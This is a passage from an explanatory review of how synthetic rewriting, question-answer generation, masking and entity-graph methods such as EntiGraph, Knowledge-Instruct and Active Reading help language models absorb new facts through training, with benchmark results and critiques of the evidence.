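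The benefit was much smaller in other models. Masking raised accuracy on Companies from 9.1% to 12.9% in Qwen3-14B and from 9.9% to 13.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Random replacement raised average accuracy across four sets of documents by ten points in Mistral-7B, but by less than one point in each of the other two models.

### What this suggests about repetition

Pulivarthi and colleagues tracked the loss on a separate set of questions and answers about the companies during training. With ordinary training, the loss reached its lowest point within seven passes and then rose sharply, while with masking or random replacement it stayed stable. The researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop each run, so late overfitting can't explain the whole difference in scores. Ordinary training did worse even at its best point, so damaging the text must also have helped the model learn more.

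*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a similar rise in loss on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. In models with 134 and 336 million weights, the loss on unseen text was lowest after about five passes and had risen by 2.8 and 2.7 after 32. Random-token replacement cut these increases to 1.6 and 2.0 but barely improved the lowest loss. Each result comes from a single run, and the loss measures prediction of general text, not recall of facts.

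Some ways of corrupting the text don't help. Maini and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random worked much worse than rephrasing. One likely reason is that these methods change the text the model learns to produce as well as the text it reads. In *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) disturb the model's internal layers instead of its input.

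Masking roughly doubled Mistral-7B's score on Companies without adding information, new wording or a new order of facts. Repetition therefore seems to work poorly partly because an unchanged text lets the model rely on the same accidental clues in every pass. This fits the biography experiments, where birth dates and cities served as such clues. If masking sometimes hides these clues, the model has to rely more on others, including the subject's name.

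But masking can't move "Velmouth" to the front of a sentence or turn a statement into a question. The best results came from combining masking with rewriting. On Companies, adding masking raised accuracy from 27.4% to 43.4% with the tenfold paraphrases and from 36.1% to 53.1% with the tenfold EntiGraph text.

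## Is it better to train on questions and answers or on prose?

Users mostly ask questions, but paraphrasing and masking leave a statement as a statement. A generator can instead turn a document into questions with answers (synthetic QA), so that the target model trains on the kind of request it will later receive. Results conflict on whether this works better than training on prose. In the comparisons that also tested a mixture of the two, the mixture did about as well as the better format alone, or clearly better.

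### How a generator writes the questions

The simplest method is to put the document in a prompt and ask for question-answer pairs. Lin and colleagues asked for every question that the document could answer, with all people, dates and places included. A more careful method has the generator first break the document into atomic facts, which are short statements that each give one piece of information and name their subject. It then writes several questions about each fact. The invented document about Hedda Quill contains three atomic facts, which could produce these pairs:

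| Fact | Question | Short answer | Answer with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedda Quill founded Tarnholm Optics. | Who founded Tarnholm Optics? | Hedda Quill | Tarnholm Optics is the lighthouse-lens maker that Hedda Quill started, so its founder is Hedda Quill. |
| Tarnholm Optics makes lenses for lighthouses. | What does Hedda Quill's company make? | Lenses for lighthouses | Hedda Quill founded Tarnholm Optics, which makes lenses for lighthouses. |
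| Tarnholm Optics has its headquarters in Velmouth. | Which company has its headquarters in Velmouth? | Tarnholm Optics | Velmouth is the home of the lens maker Tarnholm Optics, so the company is Tarnholm Optics. |

The last question gives practice in going from the town to the company, which the easy and hard paraphrases did not. Han and colleagues had a generator write question-and-answer pairs, then answer each question again with a short explanation. They used open questions even though QuALITY is a multiple-choice test, because it is hard for a generator to write options that are tempting but actually wrong.

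Training can also concentrate on the answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, used the loss

$$L_{\text{QA}} = -\frac{\log p_\theta(a_1 \mid q) + \log p_\theta(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})}{n}$$

where q is the question and a₁ to aₙ are the n tokens of the answer. The model reads the question but gets no credit for predicting it. Every weight change therefore serves to produce the fact in response to a request, whereas much of the loss on a document comes from its ordinary wording.

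The training task itself seems to affect how well a model retains facts. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues presented the same facts through different tasks. Models retained 48% of the facts after tasks such as answering questions or filling in blanks, compared with 17% after translation and 20% after converting text to a structured data format. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, also found that training directly on question-answer pairs worked better than the other formats it tried.

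But a model can memorise a question-answer pair without properly learning the fact. In one example from *FineTuneBench*, GPT-4o learned to answer that the first-pitch temperature at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees. It answered 93 degrees to a reworded version of the question, and 103 to a question about the same date in 2025.

### Does the generator ask about everything?

A model that chooses its own questions asks about some facts repeatedly and misses others. Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using Wikipedia articles about six sports events, five of them too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. They had GPT-4 write question-answer pairs until the pairs were ten times as long as the source text. They then extracted the atomic facts separately and used an embedding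 model to match questions to facts. About 20% of the facts had no matching question, and one had more than 25.

To fix this, they had GPT-4 write ten question-answer pairs for each fact on the list. When they trained GPT-4 on these sets with a low-rank adapter, accuracy rose steadily as the number of pairs per fact increased from one to five to ten. Ten pairs with three passes also beat five pairs with six passes for all six events, so new questions helped more than repeating old ones. But the training and test questions came from the same facts and nearly the same prompt, so many test questions were probably close paraphrases of training questions. That makes the test easier than answering a real user's questions.

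We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from coverage, because the sets with ten pairs per fact were 20 to 29 times as long as the source, rather than ten times. In *AFCS* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent compared such methods, giving each the same amount of training. They extracted 313 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and continued pretraining OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 20 billion tokens of synthetic text. The table shows the model's accuracy on SimpleQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia subjects that range from obscure to popular.

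| Synthetic QA used for training | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 23.1% |
| Half of the facts, with more questions about each | 4.8% | 24.8% |
| All facts, one question each | 4.9% | 25.7% |
| All facts, more than one question each | 5.3% | 27.0% |

Covering more facts helped, and so did asking about each fact more than once. The scores are low because the budget allowed only about 3,000 tokens per article. Rewriting tends to lose minor people and places, rows of tables, and exact dates. To catch these details, Wang and colleagues used separate extraction prompts for tables, lists, figures and ordinary text. In a sample of articles, these prompts extracted 82% of the facts in lists and tables, compared with 49% for a single general prompt.

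### Questions first, documents afterwards

Training on questions about some documents can also help a model learn from other documents. In the experiments with invented biographies, mixing in questions about half of the people greatly improved the model's answers about the rest. Jiang and colleagues used a pretrained model and real text to try to find out why.

They collected the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about the year 2023, which Llama 2 had mostly not seen, and had language models write roughly five questions for each article. The test used questions about 256 film articles, which the models had trained on without seeing the questions. The other 1,720 film articles were used for training along with their questions. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave exactly the right answer for each order of training.

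| Order of training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.5% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% |
| All articles, then questions about the other films | 30.3% |
| All articles and questions mixed together | 39.4% |
| Other films' articles and questions, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Other films' questions, then their articles and questions, then test articles | 48.1% |

Training on documents first and questions afterwards, the usual order, raised the score by less than three points over training on the test articles alone. Training on questions before the test articles helped much more, although none of those questions was about the films in the test. Llama 2 70B scored 46.4% with the usual order and 62.7% when it was first trained on articles and questions about other films. The smaller model scored 72.2% with the article in the prompt, so a large gap remained.

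Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model stores a document more usably if it has already learned how people will ask about it. An article may say only "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", and the model must work out that she edited *Oppenheimer*. Practice with questions could teach it to make such connections while it reads. The result agrees with the later experiments on capitals, in which practising several forms of request made new facts easier to retrieve. *FineInstructions* (2026) applies the idea to pretraining by turning the documents into requests and answers, modelled on real users' queries, and reports that models absorb knowledge more efficiently.

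### Knowledge-Instruct

The method that Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, developed at Microsoft looks like synthetic QA but contains almost no specific questions. It has six steps:

1. The generator lists every entity in the document, such as Hedda Quill, Tarnholm Optics and Velmouth.
2. For each entity, it extracts all the facts in the document, and then looks again for any it missed.
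3. It adds missing names, so that "It has its headquarters in Velmouth" becomes "Tarnholm Optics has its headquarters in Velmouth".
4. It removes duplicate facts.
5. It paraphrases each remaining fact several times.
6. A program pairs each paraphrase with one of 25 stock requests, such as "Tell me a fact about Velmouth."

The target model then trains on these requests and responses together with general instruction data. To test the method on facts that no model could know, Ovadia and colleagues created the Companies dataset that the masking experiments later used. GPT-4o wrote a profile, a product catalogue and a quarterly financial report for each invented firm, and the test has ten open questions about each text. The researchers also used 1,935 PopQA questions about obscure subjects. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

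| Training text | Companies | PopQA subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Original documents | 4.2% | 40.5% |
| Paraphrased documents | 17.7% | 49.2% |
| EntiGraph | 53.5% | 73.4% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8% | 76.8% |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 86.2% on Companies after training with Knowledge-Instruct and 13.3% after training on paraphrased documents. The extracted facts also kept most of the information needed to answer the questions. GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the Companies questions correctly with the full documents in its prompt and 95.5% with only the list of facts.

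The requests are so general that practice with questions can hardly explain the whole advantage over paraphrased documents. A more important reason is probably that every response is a complete statement that names its subject, so the model can't rely on earlier sentences to predict it. Starting from each entity in turn also gives the model practice in recalling facts in several directions. For example, after "Tell me a fact about Velmouth", it has to produce the name Tarnholm Optics.

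Part of the gap comes from the order of training. The models trained on prose were instruction-tuned afterwards in a separate round, because the prose had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. The EntiGraph model scored considerably higher on Companies before that round than after it, so it had learned more than its final score of 53.5% suggests. Knowledge-Instruct avoided this loss by combining facts and general instructions in one stage.

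### Two studies that disagree

Lin and colleagues compared synthetic QA with Active Reading, in which a model proposes ways to study a document and then writes varied texts that follow its proposals. They used the same model and about as much text as in their test of paraphrases. The model scored 47.9% on SimpleWikiQA after training on synthetic QA and 63.3% after training on Active Reading texts. On the FinanceBench questions that only require finding information, it scored 44.2% with synthetic QA and 66.2% with Active Reading. On these questions, synthetic QA was no better than paraphrases.

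Han and colleagues found the opposite on QuALITY. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote its own training text, synthetic QA gave higher accuracy than the same number of tokens of paraphrases, EntiGraph or Active Reading. Prose caught up when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote it.

Their reason is that answers need to include a short explanation. They report poor accuracy when they trained on bare answers, and they suspect that the earlier study used such answers. The prompts support this suspicion, because Lin and colleagues told the generator to make answers "as concise as possible" and gave it examples with only bare answers.

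That confirms that the studies differ, but not that this difference caused their opposite results. In the QuALITY test, the model has to write an explanation before it chooses an option, so training on explained answers gives it practice in doing that. The answer to a SimpleWikiQA question is a single name, date or number, so explanations may help less there. Short answers can also beat prose on questions of this kind. Wang and colleagues used synthetic QA with only the extracted names, dates and values as answers, and it reached 5.3% on SimpleQA, compared with 3.9% for EntiGraph and 4.0% for a set of rewrites in several styles. They did not test Active Reading, which may be harder to beat.

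The amount of text doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree either. Both found that synthetic QA works well in small quantities but that its gains then level off, at around 350 million tokens in the QuALITY experiments. But Active Reading was ahead at every scale Lin and colleagues tried, and they attribute its lead to greater variety. Neither group ran the direct check, which would be to train on explained answers and test on SimpleWikiQA.

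### Combining questions with prose

Han and colleagues then trained on both kinds of text at once. Apart from the usual replay data, the main mixture was half synthetic QA and half Active Reading documents, with the larger model writing the synthetic text. Accuracy on QuALITY followed the line

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log N$$

where N is the number of synthetic tokens and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the text therefore added about the same number of points. Synthetic QA and Active Reading on their own both levelled off, but the mixture was still improving at 700 million tokens, where it reached 67.0%, slightly above a retrieval system. Equal shares worked better than the three other ratios in the test, two of which contained mostly prose and one mostly questions.

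Combining different kinds of prose didn't have the same effect. When Han and colleagues trained on a mix of paraphrases, EntiGraph text and Active Reading documents, the results were hardly better than with Active Reading alone. They conclude that the different kinds of prose teach a model much the same thing, while questions teach it something else.

As further evidence, they compared gradients, the directions in which different texts would push a model's weights during training. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. Synthetic QA about stories and synthetic QA about patients had a similarity of at least 0.94, while QA and prose about the same documents had at most 0.26. But all the synthetic QA has the same layout, which may account for much of its similarity, and the measurement used a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

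Other groups' results on mixing QA with other text vary. Wang and colleagues replaced part of their synthetic QA with summaries, rewrites and continuations based on the same facts, and kept the total amount of training the same. Accuracy rose from 5.3% to 5.6% on SimpleQA and from 27.0% to 29.8% on PopQA. Lin and colleagues combined paraphrases, synthetic QA and Active Reading, and scored 66.7% on SimpleWikiQA, compared with 66.3% for the best version of Active Reading alone. The gain may have been small because Active Reading often includes questions of its own, or because the added answers had no explanations.

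### Questions about the wrong documents

If questions mainly teach a model how to recall what it has read, they should help even when they are about something else. Han and colleagues tested this by mixing Active Reading documents about the QuALITY stories with an equal amount of synthetic QA about the patients in LongHealth. The medical questions contain no information about the stories, but for the same amount of QuALITY text, the mixture gave higher accuracy than the story documents alone.

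Questions about the stories worked better still, even though that mixture contained fewer story documents for the same amount of QuALITY text. So synthetic QA seems both to improve the model's use of knowledge from other text and to help it learn the facts that the questions are about. The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of facts from the effect of style, because questions about stories also resemble the QuALITY test more than questions about patients do.

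It is also unclear whether the medical questions taught the model a new skill or preserved one it already had. The target model was already instruction-tuned, and long training on plain documents can damage its ability to answer in the required format. Jiang and colleagues saw this damage in their runs and added 64 question-answer pairs to prevent it. The run with story documents alone had only general web text as replay data, so the medical questions may have helped partly by preserving this ability. Replacing the medical questions with ordinary instruction data, such as requests to write a letter or solve a sum, would show how much of the gain depends on practice in recalling facts from documents.

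The film experiments are better evidence that models learn more than the format from practice questions. In one version, Jiang and colleagues took the practice questions and their articles from subjects other than film, then tested the model on questions about the film articles. Llama 2 7B answered 23.6% correctly when the practice questions came after all the articles, and 36.9% when it trained on the other subjects' articles and questions before the film articles. Both models had seen the same practice questions, so familiarity with the format can't easily explain the difference. When the earlier practice was on films instead of other subjects, the model answered 45.4% correctly. Much of the skill therefore carries over to new subjects, but practice on similar documents helps more.

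## How does rewriting around pairs of entities work, and why might it help?

Paraphrase prompts don't specify what to vary, and the generator mostly varies the wording. EntiGraph, a method from Yang and colleagues, varies the subject instead. The generator lists the people, places, things and ideas in a document, then writes about them two or three at a time. Training on this text clearly improves closed-book accuracy. Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, in which the new text links facts that the document never states together. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the improvement.

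### From a list of entities to 455 million tokens

The generator works on one document at a time. Yang and colleagues first ask it for a short summary and a list of all the significant people, places, objects and concepts. Because concepts count as entities, the list for an article about dentistry includes fluoride and enamel.

For each pair on the list, the generator then receives the whole document again, along with the two names, and writes three passages. Two retell the document, each with the emphasis on a different entity, and the third discusses how the two entities interact. The researchers tell the generator to include enough context in each passage, ideally the article's title, for a reader to know which article it is about. A similar prompt for three entities produces three retellings and one discussion.

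A list of n entities contains n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triplets. For 30 entities, that makes 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so Yang and colleagues generated text for every pair but only some of the triplets. They produced 455 million tokens of synthetic text, an average of 1.7 million tokens for each QuALITY article of about 5,000 tokens.

The invented document has four obvious entities: Hedda Quill, Tarnholm Optics, lighthouse lenses and Velmouth. They form six pairs and four triplets. The table shows what a generator might write about how the entities in each pair interact.

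| Pair | Same sentence in the document? | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| Hedda Quill, Tarnholm Optics | Yes | Hedda Quill is the founder of Tarnholm Optics. |
| Tarnholm Optics, lighthouse lenses | Yes | Lighthouse lenses are the product of Tarnholm Optics. |
| Tarnholm Optics, Velmouth | Yes | Velmouth is home to the headquarters of Tarnholm Optics. |
| Hedda Quill, lighthouse lenses | No | The company that Hedda Quill founded makes lenses for lighthouses. |
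| Hedda Quill, Velmouth | No | Hedda Quill's company has its headquarters in Velmouth. |
| Lighthouse lenses, Velmouth | No | Tarnholm Optics, a maker of lighthouse lenses, has its headquarters in Velmouth. |

Half of the pairs never appear in the same sentence in the original. In a document this short, a paraphrase may bring them together, as the "hard" paraphrase did. In a long story, two related entities can be thousands of words apart, and a paraphrase will usually keep them apart. The retellings also change which entity comes first. One that emphasises Velmouth will probably start with the town and go on to the company, which trains the target model on an order that the paraphrases lacked.

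The generator has to write about every pair of entities, even when the document hardly connects them, so it might invent a connection, such as Hedda Quill living in Velmouth. Much of the text is also interpretation. Yang and colleagues labelled a random sample of 150 sentences from the synthetic corpus and classed 53% as subjective, which they attributed to open-ended prompts about entities that are often abstract.

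### Results on stories and lectures

Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of the base version of Llama 3 8B on the synthetic corpus for two passes. Each batch had a 10% chance of coming from replay data instead. The run took about 41 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

Closed-book accuracy on QuALITY rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, higher than GPT-4's 51.3% without the articles. The researchers also trained separate copies of Llama on random samples of the corpus of different sizes. Each doubling of the number of tokens added roughly the same number of points, and accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens.

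Tang and colleagues also list 56.22% for EntiGraph on QuALITY, but they probably took the figure from the original paper, so it shouldn't count as a replication. It matches the original to two decimal places, even though their score for the untrained model differs slightly.

Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 15 lecture transcripts, totaling 124,000 tokens, from technical courses on Coursera. After training on 32 million tokens of EntiGraph text, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%. This suggests that the method also works for technical material, though the gain is modest. The researchers excluded models trained on only a few million tokens because they often failed to answer in the required format, so the results cover a narrow range of training amounts.

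Yang and colleagues also compared EntiGraph with simple synthetic QA in a preliminary experiment on QuALITY. Training on only 28 million tokens of synthetic QA gave accuracy similar to EntiGraph's. Generating those tokens cost more than $5,000 at 2024 prices, because every request contained a whole article and produced only a short set of questions. They say EntiGraph was much cheaper overall. They also prefer EntiGraph because it isn't designed for one type of task, whereas synthetic QA resembles the test. That resemblance is an advantage for a user who mainly wants answers to questions.

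### Facts as links in a graph

Yang and colleagues suggest that EntiGraph helps by rearranging the information in the documents. It adds nothing new except the generator's mistakes and general knowledge. If some sentences mention entities A and B together and others mention B and C, a model trained on them may learn both connections but not how A relates to C. A generated passage about A and C states that connection directly.

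They turn this idea into a simplified mathematical model, which I will not confuse with the language models if it is called the graph model. It treats each entity as a point and each fact as an arrow from one entity to another. Training is memorisation, so a language model knows exactly those links that its training text states. Writing synthetic text then works as follows:

1. Pick an ordered pair of entities (x, y) at random, with every pair equally likely.
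2. Find the shortest path from x to y along links in the source documents.
3. If there is a path, add a link from x to every entity on it, including y. If there is none, add nothing.

Accuracy in the graph model is the share of all ordered pairs that the language model knows. With V entities, there are V(V−1) such pairs. Let S be the set of links in the source, and let qᵢⱼ be the chance that one draw adds the link from i to j. The link is still missing after t draws with probability (1−qᵢⱼ)ᵗ, so the expected accuracy is

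$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{1}{V(V-1)}\left[\,|S| + \sum_{(i,j)\notin S}\bigl(1-(1-q_{ij})^t\bigr)\right]$$

### A case with four entities

Suppose a document states only that A founded B, B supplies C, and C stands near D. A model trained on the document learns 3 of the 12 ordered pairs: A→B, B→C and C→D. Synthetic text can add A→C, B→D and A→D, which follow from chaining these links. No chain runs backwards, so the model can learn at most 6 of the 12 pairs.

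The three missing links don't arrive equally fast. Drawing the pair (A, C) adds A→C, and so does drawing (A, D), because C lies on the path from A to D. That gives A→C a chance of 2/12 per draw. A→D has a chance of only 1/12. So does B→D, because the draw (A, D) adds links from A and not from B. The expected accuracy after t draws is

$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{3 + \left[1-\left(\tfrac{10}{12}\right)^t\right] + 2\left[1-\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^t\right]}{12}$$

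| Draws | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.43 |
| 36 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.50 |

The first 12 draws add 0.18, and the next 24 add only 0.06. As the missing links become rarer, more draws repeat what the text already states.

### The curve for a large graph

In a large graph, many links share the same chance of arriving, and Yang and colleagues group them together:

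$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here p is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and C is the share that some path connects. If k different draws would add a link, the chance that any one draw adds it is aₖ = k/(V(V−1)). The term μ(k) is the proportion of connected pairs with that chance. The result is a mixture of exponential curves, some fast and some slow. The formula holds only for large graphs, where p is tiny. For the four entities above, it would count the three original links twice and give a ceiling of 9/12.

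The ceiling depends on how well the source connects its entities. Yang and colleagues describe the process as filling in the "deductive closure" of the documents, meaning everything that follows from them. If the source links are random and each entity has λ outgoing links on average, with λ above 1, then

$$C = (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. It is the probability that a chain of links from an entity soon dies out. With 1.5 links per entity, C is about 34%, and with three it is about 88%. A document with 100 entities and three links for each states only 3% of the possible connections, yet in the graph model synthetic text could raise this to nearly 90%.

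Growth in the graph model has three stages: it is roughly linear at first, then slows down, and finally levels off. To compare this with the QuALITY results, Yang and colleagues kept three exponential terms and fitted

$$y = 64.5 - 13.8\,(0.9989)^x - 8.5\,(0.896)^x - 3.9\,(0.055)^x$$

where x is the number of synthetic tokens in millions and y is the accuracy in per cent. The curve passes close to the measured scores.

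### Does the graph model explain the gain?

A close fit is weak evidence here because the formula has seven adjustable constants. Many processes with fast and slow parts would produce a similar curve, including one in which some facts take more repetitions to learn than others. The straight line on a logarithmic scale is also consistent with other explanations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the middle stage would hold for any well-behaved curve that rises and gradually flattens, and that they chose the logarithm partly because it matched their data.

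The ceiling of 64.5% is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated far beyond the measurements. At 455 million tokens, the slowest term in the fitted formula had completed only about 39% of its eventual rise. A different formula could fit the same scores and give a different ceiling.

The graph model also conflicts with parts of the experiment. Training on the original articles lowered accuracy to 38.2%, whereas the graph model implies that it can only help, since a language model would memorise every link they state. The graph model also picks pairs at random and often repeats them, while the real generator wrote about every pair. If one passage were enough to teach a link, the full corpus would have brought accuracy to the ceiling, but accuracy was still rising and the fitted ceiling was eight points higher. This is probably because a language model needs to read a connection several times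 in different forms, which was the original reason for rewriting documents.

The assumption that language models only memorise is also too strict. Yang's dissertation keeps it, but one of the team's examples counts against it. After instruction tuning, the model trained on EntiGraph text compared a writer's commentary on dentistry with their commentary on the film *Fight Club*. Each passage in the synthetic corpus covered only one article, so the model had to connect the two itself. One example doesn't show how often it can do this. But if language models can make some connections without help, some of the synthetic text that spells them out is unnecessary.

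In another respect, the graph model underestimates EntiGraph, because its arrows run only one way. In the four-entity case, no amount of synthetic text adds a link from D back to A. A real generator is given the whole document, so it can start with D and work back to A. Rewriting might therefore teach connections that the graph model rules out.

A simpler explanation for much of the gain, suggested by the prompts, is that the target model trains on the same facts presented from many starting points and in many orders. Two of the three passages for each pair retell the whole document, and only the third is about the connection. With 30 entities, the pairs alone produce 870 retellings, 29 focused on each entity. In the biography experiments, changing the order of the facts greatly improved recall without adding any new link between people.

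EntiGraph text and paraphrases move about equally far from the source article's wording, so variety of wording is probably not the main difference between them. Yang and colleagues measured what share of the short token sequences in each also occur in the source. For four-token sequences, the share was 3.7% for EntiGraph and 3.0% for paraphrases, and for eight-token sequences it was 0.2% and 0.5%. This result fits either explanation, new links or new starting points.

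QuALITY can't distinguish between these explanations, because its questions aren't labeled by whether the answer is stated directly or requires connecting distant parts of a story. A better test would train one copy of Llama on the retellings alone and another on the same number of tokens from the discussions. The test would need little new text, because Yang and colleagues have published their corpus and their prompt puts each passage under its own heading. If the model trained on discussions did much better on questions that connect distant facts, that would be good evidence for the graph explanation.

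### Links across documents

EntiGraph never combines two documents, so its output can't describe a connection that spans both. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SoG, a method for generating text about such connections. A language model lists the entities in every paragraph of the collection, and a program links any two entities that share a paragraph. Starting from an entity and one of its paragraphs, the program moves to neighbouring entities and picks paragraphs about them that resemble the first one and may come from other documents. The program then favours paths through the entities it has used least, so that rare ones also get enough text.

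The generator turns each path into a story of causes and effects, followed by a question and a step-by-step answer. For rare entities with few links, it compares two paragraphs instead. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write the text and tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 MultiHop-RAG questions. Training on synthetic text 4.5 times as long as the source raised accuracy from 55.3% to 74.1%. The same model scored 73.5% with retrieval. Longer paths didn't help at that size. Accuracy was 74.0% for paths with one link, 71.9% for two links and 69.3% for three.

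Jiang, Ma and colleagues kept the paths within articles for QuALITY, where each question concerns a single article. Accuracy rose from 37.4% to 47.5% in the best version, slightly below their results for EntiGraph. On MultiHop-RAG, they found that EntiGraph's results stopped improving, or got worse, once its synthetic text was more than 1.5 times as long as the source. They attribute this to the lack of links between documents.

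That conclusion is doubtful. Tang and colleagues trained models on 15 million tokens of EntiGraph text, about ten times the length of the news articles. The accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B rose from 73.2% to 84.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 60.9% to 85.4%. The two studies used different starting models and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but text about single documents can evidently help a great deal on this test.

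SoG's training text also contains multi-step questions with worked answers, while EntiGraph's is prose. SoG's advantage may come from practice on these questions as much as from the links between documents. A fair comparison would give both methods questions in the same format. Asking for a causal story could also produce false claims, because two news articles that mention the same company need not describe a cause and its effect.

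### Choosing the links that a model lacks

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGen*, use a graph to decide what to write about. Their generator extracts entities and relations from the whole collection and merges repeated ones. It then rewrites each relation R as n true statements and n false ones. The target model answers "yes" or "no" to each, and the researchers compute

$$L(R) = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log P(\text{yes}\mid R_j) + \log P(\text{no}\mid \neg R_j)\Bigr]$$

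where Rⱼ is a true statement and ¬Rⱼ a false one. A high value means that the model doesn't reliably recognise the fact. The method gives priority to such relations, collects others around them in the graph, and has the generator turn each group into questions and answers.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the generated data and tested it closed-book on questions about agriculture, medicine and general knowledge. GraphGen beat the best of five other methods, including EntiGraph, by 1.1, 2.7 and 4.7 points respectively. The largest lead was on general-knowledge questions that require several facts. The scores measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer, not the percentage of correct answers. Chen and colleagues had also adapted EntiGraph, and in the medical comparison its samples averaged only 47 tokens, far shorter than the passages Yang and colleagues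 used.

The target model had already learned most of the relations. The more useful finding may be that training on less than 5% of the data, starting with the relations it had learned least well, preserved much of the performance. Training on the 30% with the highest loss also worked better than training on the 30% with the lowest. For obscure documents, the data probably couldn't be cut as much, since the model would have learned few of the relations beforehand.

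A method may not need a graph at all. *EmbGen* (2026) relates entities by the similarity of their embeddings instead of using an explicit graph of facts. Tang and colleagues go further with SPA, which uses a small fixed set of prompts. SPA scored 57.0% on QuALITY, against 56.2% for EntiGraph, and 88.4% on MultiHop-RAG with Llama 3 8B, against EntiGraph's 84.3%. Active Reading scored lower than EntiGraph on QuALITY, at 51.8%, but matched it on MultiHop-RAG, at 84.4%.

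## Should the model choose its own way to rewrite?

Paraphrase prompts, question prompts and EntiGraph each apply the same human-written plan to every document. The best plan for a biography may not suit a balance sheet, and a model that has read the document might choose a better one. In Active Reading, the generator proposes its own study strategies for each document. SEAL trains the generator to write text that improves the target model's answers. SPA uses seven fixed prompts, and with large amounts of text it has done at least as well as either Active Reading or SEAL.

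### How Active Reading works

Active Reading has two stages. In the first, the generator reads a document and lists study strategies that suit it. In the second, it receives the document again with one of those strategies and an instruction to apply it. Each strategy produces a separate text. For the invented document about Hedda Quill, this might give:

| Strategy | Text the generator might write |
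|---|---|
| Go through the facts backwards | Velmouth is home to Tarnholm Optics. The company makes lenses for lighthouses, and its founder was Hedda Quill. |
| Test yourself | Who founded Tarnholm Optics? Hedda Quill. Where does it have its headquarters? In Velmouth. |
| Picture a scene | A lighthouse shines over Velmouth. Its lens comes from Tarnholm Optics, the company that Hedda Quill founded. |

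The last text shows the risk that the generator will add details, because the document doesn't mention a lighthouse in Velmouth. Lin and colleagues found that the generator's strategies included paraphrasing, questions and answers, and concept maps, so the method covers much of what earlier methods did.

Two versions of the first prompt were tested. The task-agnostic version asks for ways to remember everything in the document, without mentioning a test. The task-specific version names the kind of test, such as a trivia competition. Given this second version, the generator first writes questions that cover the whole document, then writes a general strategy for memorising the kind of information each question covers. A question about where Tarnholm Optics is based might lead to a strategy for linking companies with towns.

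The table shows closed-book results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each kind of synthetic text came to about 4 billion words.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Synthetic QA | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, task-agnostic | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |

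Naming the test in the prompt raised accuracy by three points on SimpleWikiQA but lowered it by almost five on the FinanceBench questions about finding information. Accuracy may have dropped there because a filing contains many figures, and a generator that guesses which ones an analyst would ask about may neglect the rest. A user who doesn't know what people will ask therefore seems to lose little by using the general prompt.

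Active Reading did better than synthetic QA even though synthetic QA contained slightly more of the answers. Active Reading's texts were more varied by Lin and colleagues' measure, and the task-specific ones were the most varied.

### Rewarding the generator for better answers

In Active Reading, the generator gets no information about which strategies work. SEAL provides it through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward. The reward depends on how well a model answers questions after training on the generator's text. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a study from MIT, tested this on SQuAD passages with Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and target model. One round works as follows:

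1. The generator reads 50 passages and writes five lists of implications for each, meaning statements that follow directly or indirectly from the passage.
2. For each list, the researchers train a copy of the model on the passage and the list, using a low-rank adapter.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage closed-book. The researchers do this three times per list and average the scores.
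4. They keep the best list for each passage and train the generator to produce those 50 lists.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\bigl[r(s,\tau,\theta)\bigr]$$

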